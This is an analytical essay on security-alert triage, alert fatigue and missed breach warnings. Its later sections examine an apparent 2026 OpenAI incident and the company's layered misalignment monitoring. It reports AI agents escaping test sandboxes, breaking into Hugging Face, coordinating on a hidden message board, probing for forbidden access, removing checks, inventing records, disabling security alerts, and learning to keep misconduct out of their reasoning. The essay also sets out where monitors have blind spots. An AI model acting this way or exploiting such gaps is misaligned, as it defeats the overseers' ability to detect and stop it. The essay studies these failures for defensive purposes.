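AI systems can read the evidence behind an alarm and decide whether an analyst should see it. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports tests of language models on alarms from two public data sets. In the larger test, with 50 true and 50 false alarms, Claude 4.5 Sonnet correctly identified all the true ones and 46 of the false ones. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, got 75% right overall and tended to classify false alarms as real.

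A model that identified all 50 attacks in the test could still miss up to about 6% of attacks in general. If a model wrongly passed on 8% of NCSA's harmless alerts, the same rate as Claude's in the test, the staff would still receive about 1,100 of them a day. Real alarms may be harder or easier to judge than those in a public data set.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) gives a more worrying result. A language model reviewed every alarm from a detection system, seeing up to 25 of the events behind each one along with details such as the user's role and normal hours. The ranges cover different versions of the test:

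| | Before the AI review | After the AI review |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts per day | 32.7 | 2.7 to 3.3 |
| Attacks with an alert in the queue | 39 | 22 to 27 |
| Share of all attacks detected | 53% | 30% to 37% |

The model removed about 90% of the false alerts, but it also filtered out between 12 and 17 attacks. Missing evidence doesn't fully explain these errors, because the model closed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alarms where its input included part of an attack.

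Analysts would have good reason to trust the remaining alerts, since roughly 85% to 90% of them would be true. But no person would review the attacks that the model had closed. Under the protection formula, people would have to respond to true alerts 1.4 to 1.8 times as often to make up for the lost detections. They could do that if they had been ignoring half of the true alerts, but not if they had already been acting on 80%.

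The test covered only 114 alarms over about a day and a half, and more than half of them were true. The balance could be very different at NCSA, where successful attacks caused about one alarm in 13,000. A team that can read only a small part of its queue might also gain more from the filter than it loses, because it would miss many attacks without the filter too.

Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT) is one of the few systems that Ndichu and colleagues list as deployed in a working SOC. It learns from how analysts handled earlier alarms and closes those that look harmless. According to *CORTEX* (2025), AACT and similar systems have reportedly reduced workload meaningfully while missing few threats. But a system that copies analysts can also copy their mistakes. If analysts habitually close alarms about a real attack, a test that treats their decisions as correct will also count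 the AI as correct when it closes those alarms.

*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) describes an AI system that, besides closing or confirming an alarm, could answer "uncertain" or go back to the logs for more evidence. It was significantly more accurate than the same language models without these steps. The test used a single invented alarm and two half-hour stretches of recorded logs, one with an attack and one without. In a security operations center, an analyst could review the uncertain cases, but this would not catch alarms that the system judged confidently and wrongly.

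Checking a random sample of closed alarms is a slow way to find real attacks that were dismissed by mistake. Suppose an AI system closes 10,000 alarms a day and one of them is a real attack. An analyst who rechecks 100 of them at random each day will find an attack about once every 100 days on average. Planting known attacks among the alarms shows sooner how often the system misses attacks, at least for the kinds planted.

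### Where the logs and the surveys differ

The NCSA log supports analysts' complaints about the number of alerts. Even after automatic blocking, nine people had to deal with about 13,800 alerts a day, several times the average for a whole organization in Vectra AI's surveys. The log also confirms that very few alarms came from a successful attack. But NCSA runs an unusually open research network, and these were only network alarms. The volume and mix could be quite different at a bank, or for software that monitors individual computers.

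The log does not confirm survey estimates of how many alerts staff ignore, because Yang and colleagues counted what the monitor raised, not what analysts opened. If a survey counted every alarm without a human decision as "unaddressed", NCSA's unaddressed rate would be 45% or more, even if staff had carefully read everything the router left them.

The surveys also highlight real alerts that nobody reads, but four of NCSA's 11 known attacks raised no relevant alarm. Hiring more analysts or persuading them to trust the monitor would not have revealed those four. A lower alarm threshold might have, but only if the monitor had picked up some sign of them.

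Most alert logs can't show misses of this kind because a missed attack leaves no entry. NCSA knew about its four missed attacks because someone else noticed them and the SOC wrote a report. Other attacks may have gone unnoticed by everyone, and some may be among the 24% of alarms whose cause the researchers could not identify.

A security operations center could estimate what share of attacks its alarms miss by having a separate team search for intruders without using the alarms. If the team found ten attacks and six of them had also raised alarms, the estimated detection rate would be about 60%. This estimate would be too high if both methods tended to find the same easily detected attacks, because the team would also miss the attacks that are hardest to detect.

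## Cases in which a real warning was set aside

Four of the 11 successful attacks at the Illinois supercomputing center raised no relevant alarm. In several better-known breaches, the detector worked and someone saw the alert, but the attack still went ahead. Commentators often blame alert fatigue. Accounts of four such cases, from 2013 to 2026, give some idea of whether staff had stopped trusting their alarms, had too many to read, or read the right one and misjudged it.

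### Target, 2013

In late 2013, thieves stole the details of 40 million payment cards from Target, a large US retailer, along with personal information on up to 70 million customers. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructed the breach from press reports and outside analyses while Target was still investigating.

Target's antivirus software detected malicious behavior on a server around November 28. A newer tool from the security company FireEye raised urgent alerts on November 30, when the thieves installed software to move card data out of the network. It raised more when they updated that software around midnight on December 2. Analysts in Bangalore passed the November 30 alerts to headquarters in Minneapolis, where staff decided against immediate action, according to NDTV's *Target declined to act on early alerts of cyber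 breach*. Card data began leaving the network on December 2. Target learned of the theft ten days later from the Department of Justice.

A court document from a lawsuit over the breach claims that Target also ignored earlier alerts on November 24, 25 and 26, according to NAFCU, a trade association for credit unions.

Target said that its team had evaluated the activity and "determined that it did not warrant immediate follow up", according to Dark Reading's *Target Ignored Data Breach Alarms*. On that account, the team examined a real alert and misjudged it. The committee's staff suggested that analysts may instead have taken the alert for a false positive because the system raised alarms so often. This was a guess, since the committee had no figures on how often the system did so. The alert carried the generic name "malware.binary", which gave analysts little idea of what the software had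 found.

The staff may also have been overloaded with alerts. In Forrester's *Target Breach*, an industry analyst asked how many other alerts they were receiving and thought these could have been lost among them. Target's statement that the alerts were evaluated doesn't settle the matter, because the evaluation could have been a quick glance. The most useful evidence would be how many "malware.binary" alerts there were in the previous few months and how many had proved false.

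Target's security team had earlier turned off a function in FireEye's tool that could automatically delete malicious software. The team may have feared disruption from false alarms, as most security operations centers do.

*Target ignored its own warning system* (2014), a post on a website that tracks data breaches, describes what sounds like a clearer cry-wolf effect at another retailer, Neiman Marcus. Hackers there set off almost 60,000 alarms, which staff ignored as false positives. After staff dismissed the first few, the repetition may have made it seem that a faulty rule was causing the rest.

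### The Irish health service, 2021

Early on May 14, 2021, criminals ran ransomware on the computers of Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive (HSE). The ransomware encrypted files so that the HSE couldn't use them without a key, and recovery took more than four months. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review commissioned by the HSE's board, found that software had detected the attacker several times in the preceding weeks. The HSE opened no investigation in response to these detections.

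The first warning came on March 31, when antivirus software on the first infected computer detected two tools that ransomware groups often use. The software was set to report such tools without blocking them, and PwC found that the HSE did not monitor it, so the alarm may never have reached a person. If nobody had the job of reading the alerts, neither lost trust in them nor a long queue can explain why this one was missed.

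In the week of the attack, at least four organizations on or connected to the health network received warnings about the same attacker:

| Organization | Warning | Response | Result on May 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Health | May 13: its security provider reported a potential attack | Contacted the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and hired outside responders, who installed detection software on most systems | Ransomware blocked on the vast majority of systems |
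| Hospital A | May 12: alerts of malicious activity | Hired outside responders, reset 4,500 passwords and changed its firewall | Avoided the ransomware |
| Hospital C | May 10: antivirus alerts for a tool ransomware groups use | Asked its security provider, who said the risk was low | Files encrypted |
| HSE | May 12 and 13: emails from its security provider and a query from Hospital A | Scanned two servers, asked for restarts and blamed Hospital A | Files encrypted across most of its systems |

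PwC does not name the hospitals, but *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), by Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General, identifies Beaumont Hospital as the one that alerted the HSE on May 12.

HSE staff read these warnings and ran the scans on the day the provider asked for them. The next day, the provider told them about threats that the antivirus software had not dealt with on at least 16 systems, and the security team asked colleagues to restart the servers. Hospital A had asked about two internet addresses, and the HSE found that both belonged to its own servers. It still concluded that the suspicious activity had started at the hospital, but the attacker had reached the hospital from the HSE. The Irish Times' *Timeline to a cyberattack* reports that, because of this mistake, the HSE did not seek more outside help or contact the NCSC.

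These judgments were wrong. The newspaper quotes PwC's explanation that the HSE had "insufficient cybersecurity expertise to understand the significance of these detections". Nothing in the timeline suggests that staff doubted the alarms because earlier ones had been false. The HSE's risk register had put the probability of a serious cyber incident at 75%. Overload may have contributed, since the equivalent of about 15 full-time security staff, two of them students, covered more than 70,000 devices. But the provider's emails got a response within a day.

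Asking an expert does not always help. Hospital C's security provider said the antivirus software had removed the threat, but PwC found that the software had failed to isolate the malicious files.

PwC concluded that a response like the department's or Hospital A's would probably have prevented the widespread encryption. The comparison is informative because they all faced the same attacker in the same week. However, the HSE's warning may have been less clear. The department heard about a potential attack on its network, while the HSE heard about "unhandled threat events", which could sound like a maintenance problem to someone without the right training.

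### 3CX, 2023

3CX makes internet telephone software and says that more than 600,000 companies use it. In March 2023, attackers hid malicious code in official versions of its desktop app. *3CX Supply Chain Compromise* (2023), an advisory from Ireland's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, notes that the app carried a valid digital signature. Customers therefore had good reason to trust it.

SentinelOne's security software, which some 3CX customers used, flagged the 3CX app as malicious and blocked it for about a week. On March 22, 2023, one customer asked on 3CX's forum whether anyone else was getting these alerts (Goodin, 2023, *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action*). TechTarget reported that forum moderators appeared to blame an error by SentinelOne and told customers to contact that company. On March 29, another security company, CrowdStrike, announced that the app had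 been compromised.

Goodin wrote that 3CX had known about the alerts for a week and done nothing. The company's chief executive, Nick Galea, denied ignoring them. Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023) quotes his email to The Register, in which he said his team had checked the app on VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many antivirus programs. The scan found nothing, so the team considered the alert a false positive. "It's not unusual for VoIP apps," he added, referring to internet telephone software. The team checked again a few days later and got the same result.

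This is the best evidence of a cry-wolf effect in the four cases, because Galea cited earlier false alarms as a reason to doubt the alert. He was defending his company at the time, and when CrowdStrike made its announcement it was unclear whether 3CX's security team had investigated. But his explanation is believable. Attackers rarely manage to corrupt a software company's own product, so an alert about a signed app from a known supplier will usually be false.

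The VirusTotal check was weaker evidence than it seemed. A clear result is reassuring only if the scan would probably have caught the attack. Suppose the team had thought there was a 5% chance that the alert was real. If the scan catches 95% of such attacks and clears 99% of harmless files, a clear result lowers that chance to about 0.3%. If it catches only 20% of such attacks because the code is new, a clear result lowers the chance only to about 4%. Repeating the scan a few days later adds little unless antivirus companies have learned about the attack since the first scan.

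3CX also scanned its code for malicious files before release and found nothing, according to CyberScoop's *‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack*. That scan probably had the same weakness. Examining what the app did on a customer's computer would have been a more independent test.

The number of customers who complained also added little evidence, since they were reporting one product's detection of the same few files. Alerts from other companies' products were stronger evidence, and TechTarget mentions two, from Sophos and ESET.

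Customers who trusted the moderators could have set their security software to ignore the app. Elastic Security Labs' *Elastic users protected from SUDDENICON's supply chain attack* (2023) advised against adding 3CX alerts of this kind to exception lists, whichever product had raised them. An exception made that week would have let the malicious code run and silenced any further alarms about it.

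### OpenAI, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks on a computer) got out of the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

OpenAI published a technical report on the breach in August. It describes these signals:

| Date | Signal | Response |
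|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent use an improvised message board, and saw agents with internet access they were not supposed to have | None described |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged port sweeps, in which a program checks many machines for open connections | Responders traced them to a hacking test; on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
| July 5 | An alert followed the failure of a shared software server | Responders found that agents had taken control of the server, shut it down and rebuilt it; testing resumed on July 7 |
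| July 19 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the tests and, on July 20, connected its agents with the breach |

The responders who examined the June 27 alert found that agents in the test were using the shared server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. Staff who had stopped believing alarms, or had no time for them, would probably not have learned this much. OpenAI doesn't say how many alerts the on-call staff were handling, so fatigue can't be ruled out, but its account suggests that the responders misjudged how serious the activity was.

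It also points to poor escalation. The responders knew about the message board on June 27. On July 5 and 6, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were deciding how to deal with the compromised server, but OpenAI writes that neither the board's existence nor its significance was apparent to them.

OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff thought the test could continue. They may have taken the alert for a benign trigger, because a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking. The activity was worrying because the agents had gone beyond the machines they were meant to attack.

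OpenAI explains in general terms that agents can behave in new ways that don't fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognizing such behavior may take specialists from several teams. It concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. It has since changed its monitoring and its rules for escalating alerts, and says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

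The novelty of the behavior excuses the response in May and June better than the response in July. By July 5, responders knew that an intruder had administrator control of a server inside the company. Any security team would treat that as serious, whether the intruder was a person or a program. OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes it knew about. But two days later it resumed hacking tests with agents that had just shown they would look for a way out, and on July 8 the agents reached the internet through a different flaw.

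Stopping the one test on June 27 might not have prevented the breach, because agents in other tests could have found the same flaw in July. Pausing all the hacking tests until the environment was secure would have been more likely to prevent it, but would have delayed the research somewhat.

OpenAI's report doesn't mention any alarm inside the company for the break-in at Hugging Face. The July 19 alert came from separate activity against OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face had announced the breach three days earlier, and OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected. OpenAI therefore seems to have missed the attack while it was happening, as well as misjudging earlier warnings.

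The security company CrowdStrike helped validate the main findings in this account, and two outside AI research groups, METR and Redwood Research, assessed how the models had behaved. That assessment did not cover the decisions staff made on June 27, so the public explanation of those decisions comes mainly from OpenAI.

### A Soviet missile alarm, 1983

Sometimes the person who sets an alarm aside is right. Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a warning center near Moscow, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. No missiles arrived. The usual explanation is that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

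Petrov later gave several reasons for his decision. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, ground radar had not confirmed the launches, and he did not fully trust the new satellite system. He also said he had not been certain.

Petrov reasoned much as 3CX did. Both faced an alarm about something very unlikely, from a single detector that they had reason to doubt, and a second check found nothing. Petrov's second check was better, because radar works differently from a satellite that detects the heat of a launch, so the same sunlight was unlikely to cause errors in both. It still couldn't give him certainty, since ground radar can detect a missile only after it has risen above the horizon.

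They also differed in how much harm a false alarm could do. If Petrov had reported an attack and his superiors had believed him, a false alarm could have started a nuclear war. 3CX risked only the embarrassment and expense of withdrawing an app for a few days. Under the classic threshold rule, a 4% chance that the alert was real would have justified withdrawal if spreading malicious code to customers was more than about 24 times as bad as withdrawing a harmless app, which it almost certainly was. By this test, 3CX made a poor decision even given what it knew at the time. The same reasoning counts against the advice of June 27 at OpenAI, where the alternative was to interrupt a test.

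### The alerts that inquiries never see

Petrov's decision became famous because of what was at stake. People who correctly set aside an ordinary alert seldom attract any attention, and this distorts the evidence from inquiries. Suppose a group of companies receives 1,000 urgent alerts in a year, of which ten are real, and their staff handle them like this:

| | Real attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
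| Staff act on the alert | 8 (attack stopped) | 90 (wasted effort) |
| Staff set the alert aside | 2 (disaster and inquiry) | 900 (nothing happens) |

The staff set aside 902 alerts and were right about 900 of them, or 99.8%. The two inquiries cover only the other two, in which staff ignored a clear warning. Someone who reads both may conclude that staff should act on every urgent alert. That would have stopped both attacks, but it would also have led to 900 more needless responses, which neither inquiry had reason to count. BioWatch is unusual in having a public count of alarms that officials set aside without harm.

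The same selection makes it hard to show that false alarms cause neglect. If 95% of companies have mostly false alarms, about 95% of breached companies will have them too, even if false alarms have no effect on how staff respond. Finding many false alarms at a breached company is therefore weak evidence that they caused neglect. An investigator would have to compare the company with similar ones that acted on their warnings. PwC could make a similar comparison in Ireland only because the same attacker had entered several organizations at once.

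Hindsight also makes the neglected alert look clearer than it was, because people who know how events turned out tend to overestimate how predictable they were. Schneier (2014), in *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach*, quotes a Businessweek report that Target's alarms should have been "impossible to miss". According to the same passage, however, investigators found them by poring over logs after the Justice Department had told Target about the breach. An investigator who knows which server was attacked, and when, can search for the relevant alerts, whereas the analysts had to pick them out from everything else that arrived that week.

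Organizations have an incentive to cite hindsight because it makes a bad decision look like bad luck. Target and OpenAI both used the phrase "with the benefit of hindsight" about their warnings. This defense is weaker when others made the right decision at the time, as the Department of Health and Hospital A did.

An inquiry could test for hindsight bias by mixing the neglected alert with ordinary alerts from the same weeks and giving them all to analysts who don't know which one mattered. If most of them also pass over it, the alert was less clear than it looks now. If most of them escalate it, the inquiry should ask what about the original staff or their working conditions made them respond differently.

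To look for a cry-wolf effect, the inquiry would also need to check the team's records of similar alerts over the previous year or so and see whether staff investigated fewer of them even in quiet weeks.

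## Alarms about AI agents inside AI companies

The alerts that OpenAI's staff examined before the July breach came from tools that monitor servers and networks. A company can also monitor what its agents write. Many AI models work through a task in text, called a chain of thought, before they act. A second model can read this text along with the commands the agent runs. If the agent writes that it will look for a way around a restriction, the second model can raise an alarm before anything unusual appears in a network log.

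By March 2026, OpenAI had an AI monitor for its internal coding agents. It ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's own models, and reviewed sessions after they ended, according to Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*. It looked for behavior that conflicted with the user's intent or company rules, and it sent suspicious cases to people. The monitor covered tens of millions of interactions, according to a news report, *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*.

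People can read only a tiny share of what AI agents do inside an AI company. Suppose a monitor examines 10 million interactions and passes 1,000 to staff, an alert rate of one in 10,000. That rate keeps the workload manageable, but it doesn't show whether the monitor works. The alerts might include 900 of the 1,000 interactions in which an agent misbehaved, or only ten of 5,000. Some might come from employees who triggered the monitor on purpose to test it. To tell these cases apart, the company would have to record how each alert turned out and estimate how many problems the monitor missed.

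### From probe to page

The July breach began in hacking tests where OpenAI was not running its misbehavior monitors, according to the Spanish-language news site Diario TI. A better alert threshold would therefore not have helped.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026) describes a much larger system, with four automated layers followed by a human response. "Misalignment" here means behavior that departs from what the company intended, such as deception or unauthorized actions. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, the system covers every test and every run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. The system also covers all internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

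The table follows a million sessions, ten of them bad, through the four layers. The descriptions come from press accounts of OpenAI's post, and the numbers are invented:

| Layer | What it examines | Harmless sessions still flagged | Bad sessions still flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probes | Patterns in the model's internal activity | 100,000 | 9.5 |
| AI reviewer | Recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools | 2,000 | 8.6 |
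| Investigating agent | The agent's full history and the purpose of the task | 100 | 7.7 |
| Check against other records | Network logs, system data and earlier incidents | 10 | 7.3 |

The example assumes that the probes catch 95% of bad sessions and flag 10% of harmless ones. The reviewer then keeps 90% of the bad sessions it receives and 2% of the harmless ones, the investigator keeps 90% and 5%, and the last check keeps 95% and 10%. Staff would receive about 17 alerts, and about 42% of them would be true.

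OpenAI tunes the real probes to catch as much as possible, even if that means more false alarms. This is sensible under the classic threshold rule, because a false alarm at this stage uses only a little computing. The later layers take more computing to run but examine far fewer sessions. The investigating agent, for example, can write and run its own code in an isolated environment to test an explanation.

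The layers also miss real cases. No layer in the example misses more than one bad session in ten, but together they miss more than a quarter. Making the probes more sensitive can recover few of these sessions, since later layers miss most of them.

According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI uses separate investigators for security and alignment research. The security investigator looks for cases that may need intervention, such as an agent that has left its isolated environment. The alignment investigator looks for behavior worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger. This separation should keep interesting but harmless cases out of the queue for urgent alerts. For sensitive work, including training, tests and internal Codex use, the security investigator checks other records before deciding whether to alert a person. For other work, it can alert staff directly.

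A page is an urgent alert to the person on duty. Where paging is on, high-priority pages usually reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes of the initial alert.

Alarms too minor for a page can be useful in bulk. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that the company tracks flags over the course of training to spot emerging behavior, and uses them in deciding whether to continue, change or pause a run. Such tracking might have helped before July. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model in the breach and found that the model had probed its surroundings for forbidden access increasingly often as training went on. A rising count of flags could have revealed this even if no single instance deserved a page.

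OpenAI also monitors some of its customers' agents, but it does not routinely send flagged cases to its own reviewers. The system can pause a conversation for the user to examine, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. Those customers therefore have to sort true alarms from false ones, much like companies that hire an outside SOC.

### Whether the layers make the same mistakes

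The example assumed that each layer's errors were independent. OpenAI's August report on the breach calls for overlapping, independent controls, but two language models that read the same transcript may not make independent errors. If an agent's reasoning contains a harmless phrase that sounds like a plan to deceive someone, both the reviewer and the investigator could misread it.

If a tenth of the reviewer's 2,000 false alarms always got past the investigator too, and the final check still rejected nine in ten of the false alarms that reached it, staff would get 29 false pages rather than ten. The share of pages that were true would fall from 42% to 20%.

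The overlap could be largest when the monitor and the agent are closely related. OpenAI tested monitors built on three versions of GPT-5.6 and found that the Sol version caught significantly more than the other two, though it acknowledged that part of this advantage came from instructions written to suit Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the July breach. If an agent built on Sol produced a poor justification for breaking a rule, a monitor built on Sol might accept it. OpenAI could measure how often this happens by giving the same cases to monitors from different model families and comparing their mistakes.

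Some of the layers do use different information. The probes measure internal activity, which may reveal something that the agent's text does not. Network logs can conflict with an agent's account of what it did. But the reviewer sees the same context that the agent had when it acted. This helps the reviewer judge what the agent could have known, but anything in that context that misled the agent could also mislead the reviewer.

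Shared misses do less harm than shared false alarms within the chain. Every layer has to flag a bad session for it to produce a page, so if the reviewer wrongly clears one, it doesn't matter whether the investigator would have cleared it too. If both missed the same 10% of bad sessions, together they would flag 90%, compared with 81% if their errors were independent. Shared misses become a problem when a company uses one layer to find what another has missed.

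### Reading a sample of what the probes pass

OpenAI is still evaluating whether its probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes did not flag. Few of the detection systems described so far include a similar check of unflagged cases.

With a random sample, the company can estimate how many bad sessions the probes miss. If the probes pass a million sessions, the reviewer reads 50,000 of them. Two bad sessions in the sample would imply about 40 in the million, though with so few cases the true number could plausibly be from 5 to 145. If the sample contains no bad sessions, there could still be up to about 60 in the million, at 95% confidence.

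These estimates assume that the reviewer detects every bad session it reads. If it detects only 60%, finding two bad sessions implies about 67 among the million, and if it finds none, there could still be as many as 100. An agent that leaves its intentions out of its written reasoning may get past both the reviewer and the probes, and a larger sample would not correct for that.

False alarms, by contrast, make the estimate too high. A reviewer that flags 2% of harmless sessions would flag about 1,000 in the sample. If the investigator kept 5% of those flags, 50 harmless sessions would remain alongside the two bad ones. Counting all 52 as misses would give an estimate of 1,040 misses among the million sessions instead of 40. People would have to examine the 52 sessions before the company could rely on the estimate.

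Random review is a weak alarm for a single bad session, which has a 95% chance of going unread. It works better when an incident involves many sessions. If 50 unflagged sessions are part of the same incident, the reviewer has about a 92% chance of reading at least one. The reviewer would still have to recognize the problem from only part of the incident, which may be difficult if the agents are only dangerous together.

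The most sensitive traffic, which includes training runs for the most capable models and internal Codex sessions, skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewer. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity, which could mean that they would flag too much of this traffic to save any work. The reviewer checks these sessions at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarizes its earlier work to free up space, and OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

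Because no probes screen the sessions first, the 5% sample has nothing to measure there. The company would instead need to sample sessions that the reviewer has cleared and have a person or a more thorough investigator check them. OpenAI says it evaluates the system partly by auditing current internal traffic, and such an audit could supply the missing figure.

### Thirty minutes to clear a page

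In its August report, OpenAI announced a rule for the most serious alerts. If the safety, security and research teams receive a page and cannot "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that it is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule thus calls for a pause when responders are unsure, whereas the HSE and 3CX carried on while they were unsure.

The cost of a false page depends mainly on how often staff can clear it in time to avoid a pause. In a hypothetical example, three people spend half an hour on each page, at a total cost of $300, and a pause costs $200,000 in idle computers and delayed research. If staff clear 80% of false pages within the time limit, the average false page costs about $40,300. If they clear 95%, it costs about $10,300. Giving responders the evidence they need to clear pages quickly could therefore save more money than modestly reducing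 the number of pages.

Even if the chance of a real breach is only 1%, a $200,000 pause is justified if the breach would cost more than about $20 million. After its agents gained unauthorized access to Australian and US government websites, OpenAI began searching old data to find out how far the problem went. The search reportedly costs more than $500,000 a day, according to The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash*. At that rate, the search alone would cost $20 million in 40 days, not counting any harm to others.

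The rule does not remove the cry-wolf effect, because staff can avoid a pause by deciding the page is false. Someone who has cleared 50 false pages in a row may clear the next one after a glance, and the deadline adds to the pressure to decide quickly. The company could check for this by planting test pages and recording how long staff spend on each page.

The term "false positive" is also ambiguous. Responders could have applied it to the June 27 alert, which correctly reported activity that they traced to a hacking test. The rule would work better if it required responders to show that the agent had permission for what it did.

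The company acknowledged that false alarms prevented round-the-clock paging for everything. The August report had said that the most severe alerts would page someone at any hour. By October, Diario TI reported, only alerts from training the most capable models could page someone at night. Alerts from other traffic could do so only during working hours, and paging was off for internal Codex use.

A 40-hour working week leaves about three-quarters of all hours uncovered, so an alarm on Friday evening could wait about 60 hours for someone to read it. Restricting pages to working hours may still be right, because staff woken by a page they distrust may not respond properly, and they may become slower to respond to pages about training.

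A lower base rate of misbehavior could explain why the same monitor is useful in training but a nuisance in everyday coding. In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI ran the hacking test with the software and instructions that surround its commercial Codex agent. The models' tendency to attack systems outside the task was less than 1% of what it was under the plainer instructions used in research. If half of a monitor's alarms were true in the research setting, at most about 1% would be true in the Codex setting at the same threshold. The experiment covered only one kind of misbehavior, and OpenAI has not said that it turned off Codex paging because of a low base rate.

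The same reasoning supports a lower threshold where trouble is more likely. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on their improvised message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. The company knows which tasks no model has solved, so it could watch agents more closely during those tasks.

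Some critical alerts can already pause the work automatically while staff investigate. OpenAI is also building a safeguard that would pause the work whenever nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. Work would then no longer continue when an alert goes unread on a Friday evening, but every unread false alarm would also stop someone's experiment. An AI company can probably tolerate more automatic pauses in its research than most SOCs can in ordinary business, because a false alarm delays an experiment rather than cutting off a customer. If pauses become frequent, though, researchers will have good reason to ask for a higher threshold.

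### The September escape and the July replay

In September 2026, a model found a way to reach the internet during a training run in an environment that should have been isolated. The new system's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way, according to Business Today. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its most capable models while it strengthened the isolation. The Tribune reports that a pause in training lasted 11 days and ended on October 1.

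This is a much better response than the one in July. The alarm was true, someone read it at once, and the company accepted a long interruption to its most important work. But the alarm came from the only kind of traffic for which staff can be paged at any hour, so it does not show how quickly they would respond to an alarm from a test or a coding session.

One detection can't show how many escapes the monitors miss. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about possible unauthorized activity by its agents. The company probably wouldn't need an expensive search of old data if its monitors had caught all of this activity at the time. Some of the activity may date from before the expansion, and that part would be weak evidence of how well the current system works.

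OpenAI also replayed the recorded behavior from the July breach with its current monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI believes responders would have had time to stop the agents. Both this result and the account of the September escape come from OpenAI, and Diario TI notes that no independent check of the replay has been published.

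In OpenAI's August timeline, agents reached the public internet early on July 8, about three days before they obtained secrets from Hugging Face's systems. Another agent broke out of its test environment on July 9 and got onto the internet that night. This later escape fits the 30-hour figure better as the replay's starting point. If the replay did start there, it doesn't show whether the monitors would have noticed the earlier escape.

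OpenAI had also studied this incident for months before it published the result, so its monitors may be better at recognizing behavior their designers have already examined than new behavior. A monitor that paged staff about every session would also have caught the agents sooner, so a replay of the breach alone cannot show how many false pages the same settings would produce in an ordinary week.

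The human response is harder to replay. If staff review alerts from tests only during working hours, as the reported rules suggest, an alert on the night of Thursday, July 9, would have waited until Friday morning. Staff would still have had time to act before the break-in on Saturday. If the escape had happened on a Friday night, the 30 hours could have run out before anyone came to work, unless the system paused the test automatically.

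A stronger test would use incidents that the monitor's designers had not seen, mixed into several weeks of normal traffic. OpenAI's "auditor agents", which change tasks and settings to find ways of making a model misbehave, could supply such incidents. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, or inventing replacement records without telling the user. The company says it can use these cases to test whether its safeguards would detect and contain the behavior. It also tests the monitors on simulated attacks and artificial transcripts, but its October post included no detection rates, according to Diario TI.

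METR and Redwood Research found several gaps in an earlier version of the monitoring, most of which OpenAI says it has closed.

### When training changes what the monitor can see

An AI model, unlike a tornado, can change in response to alarms about it if the company uses those alarms in training. Lowering a model's reward when its reasoning reveals misconduct may produce a model that continues the misconduct but leaves it out of its reasoning. OpenAI says it has observed this effect.

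OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a training sample sets off a misalignment monitor, and keeps the sample in training. This preserves the monitor's ability to detect the behavior, but training may continue to reward the flagged behavior. OpenAI uses other methods to discourage it, including separate reward models that score behavior during training. A model might learn to hide misconduct from those too, and hiding it from one AI evaluator may also hide it from another.

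Written reasoning seems to be becoming less dependable as evidence. OpenAI believes that advanced models, including Astra, have more control over what their reasoning reveals, Diario TI reports. In its documentation for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says that the model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. Thezvi is pessimistic about the trend but accepts that monitors can probably still catch particular attempts when they see both the reasoning and the actions.

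A drop in alerts is hard to interpret. A company might see half as many alerts from a new model because the model misbehaves half as often, or because the monitor catches half as much of its misbehavior. The share of alerts that are true could be the same in both cases, so staff would have no reason to trust the system less. Planting test cases and reviewing random samples of the model's activity can help show which explanation is right, if the reviewer has evidence other than the model's own text.

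An agent can also interfere with an alarm without trying to hide anything. In one case OpenAI disclosed, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include notifications from the monitoring system and turned off the security alerts. A monitor that only counts alarms would have recorded a quiet period. A regular test signal would reveal that the channel had stopped working, because a missing signal would trigger a check.

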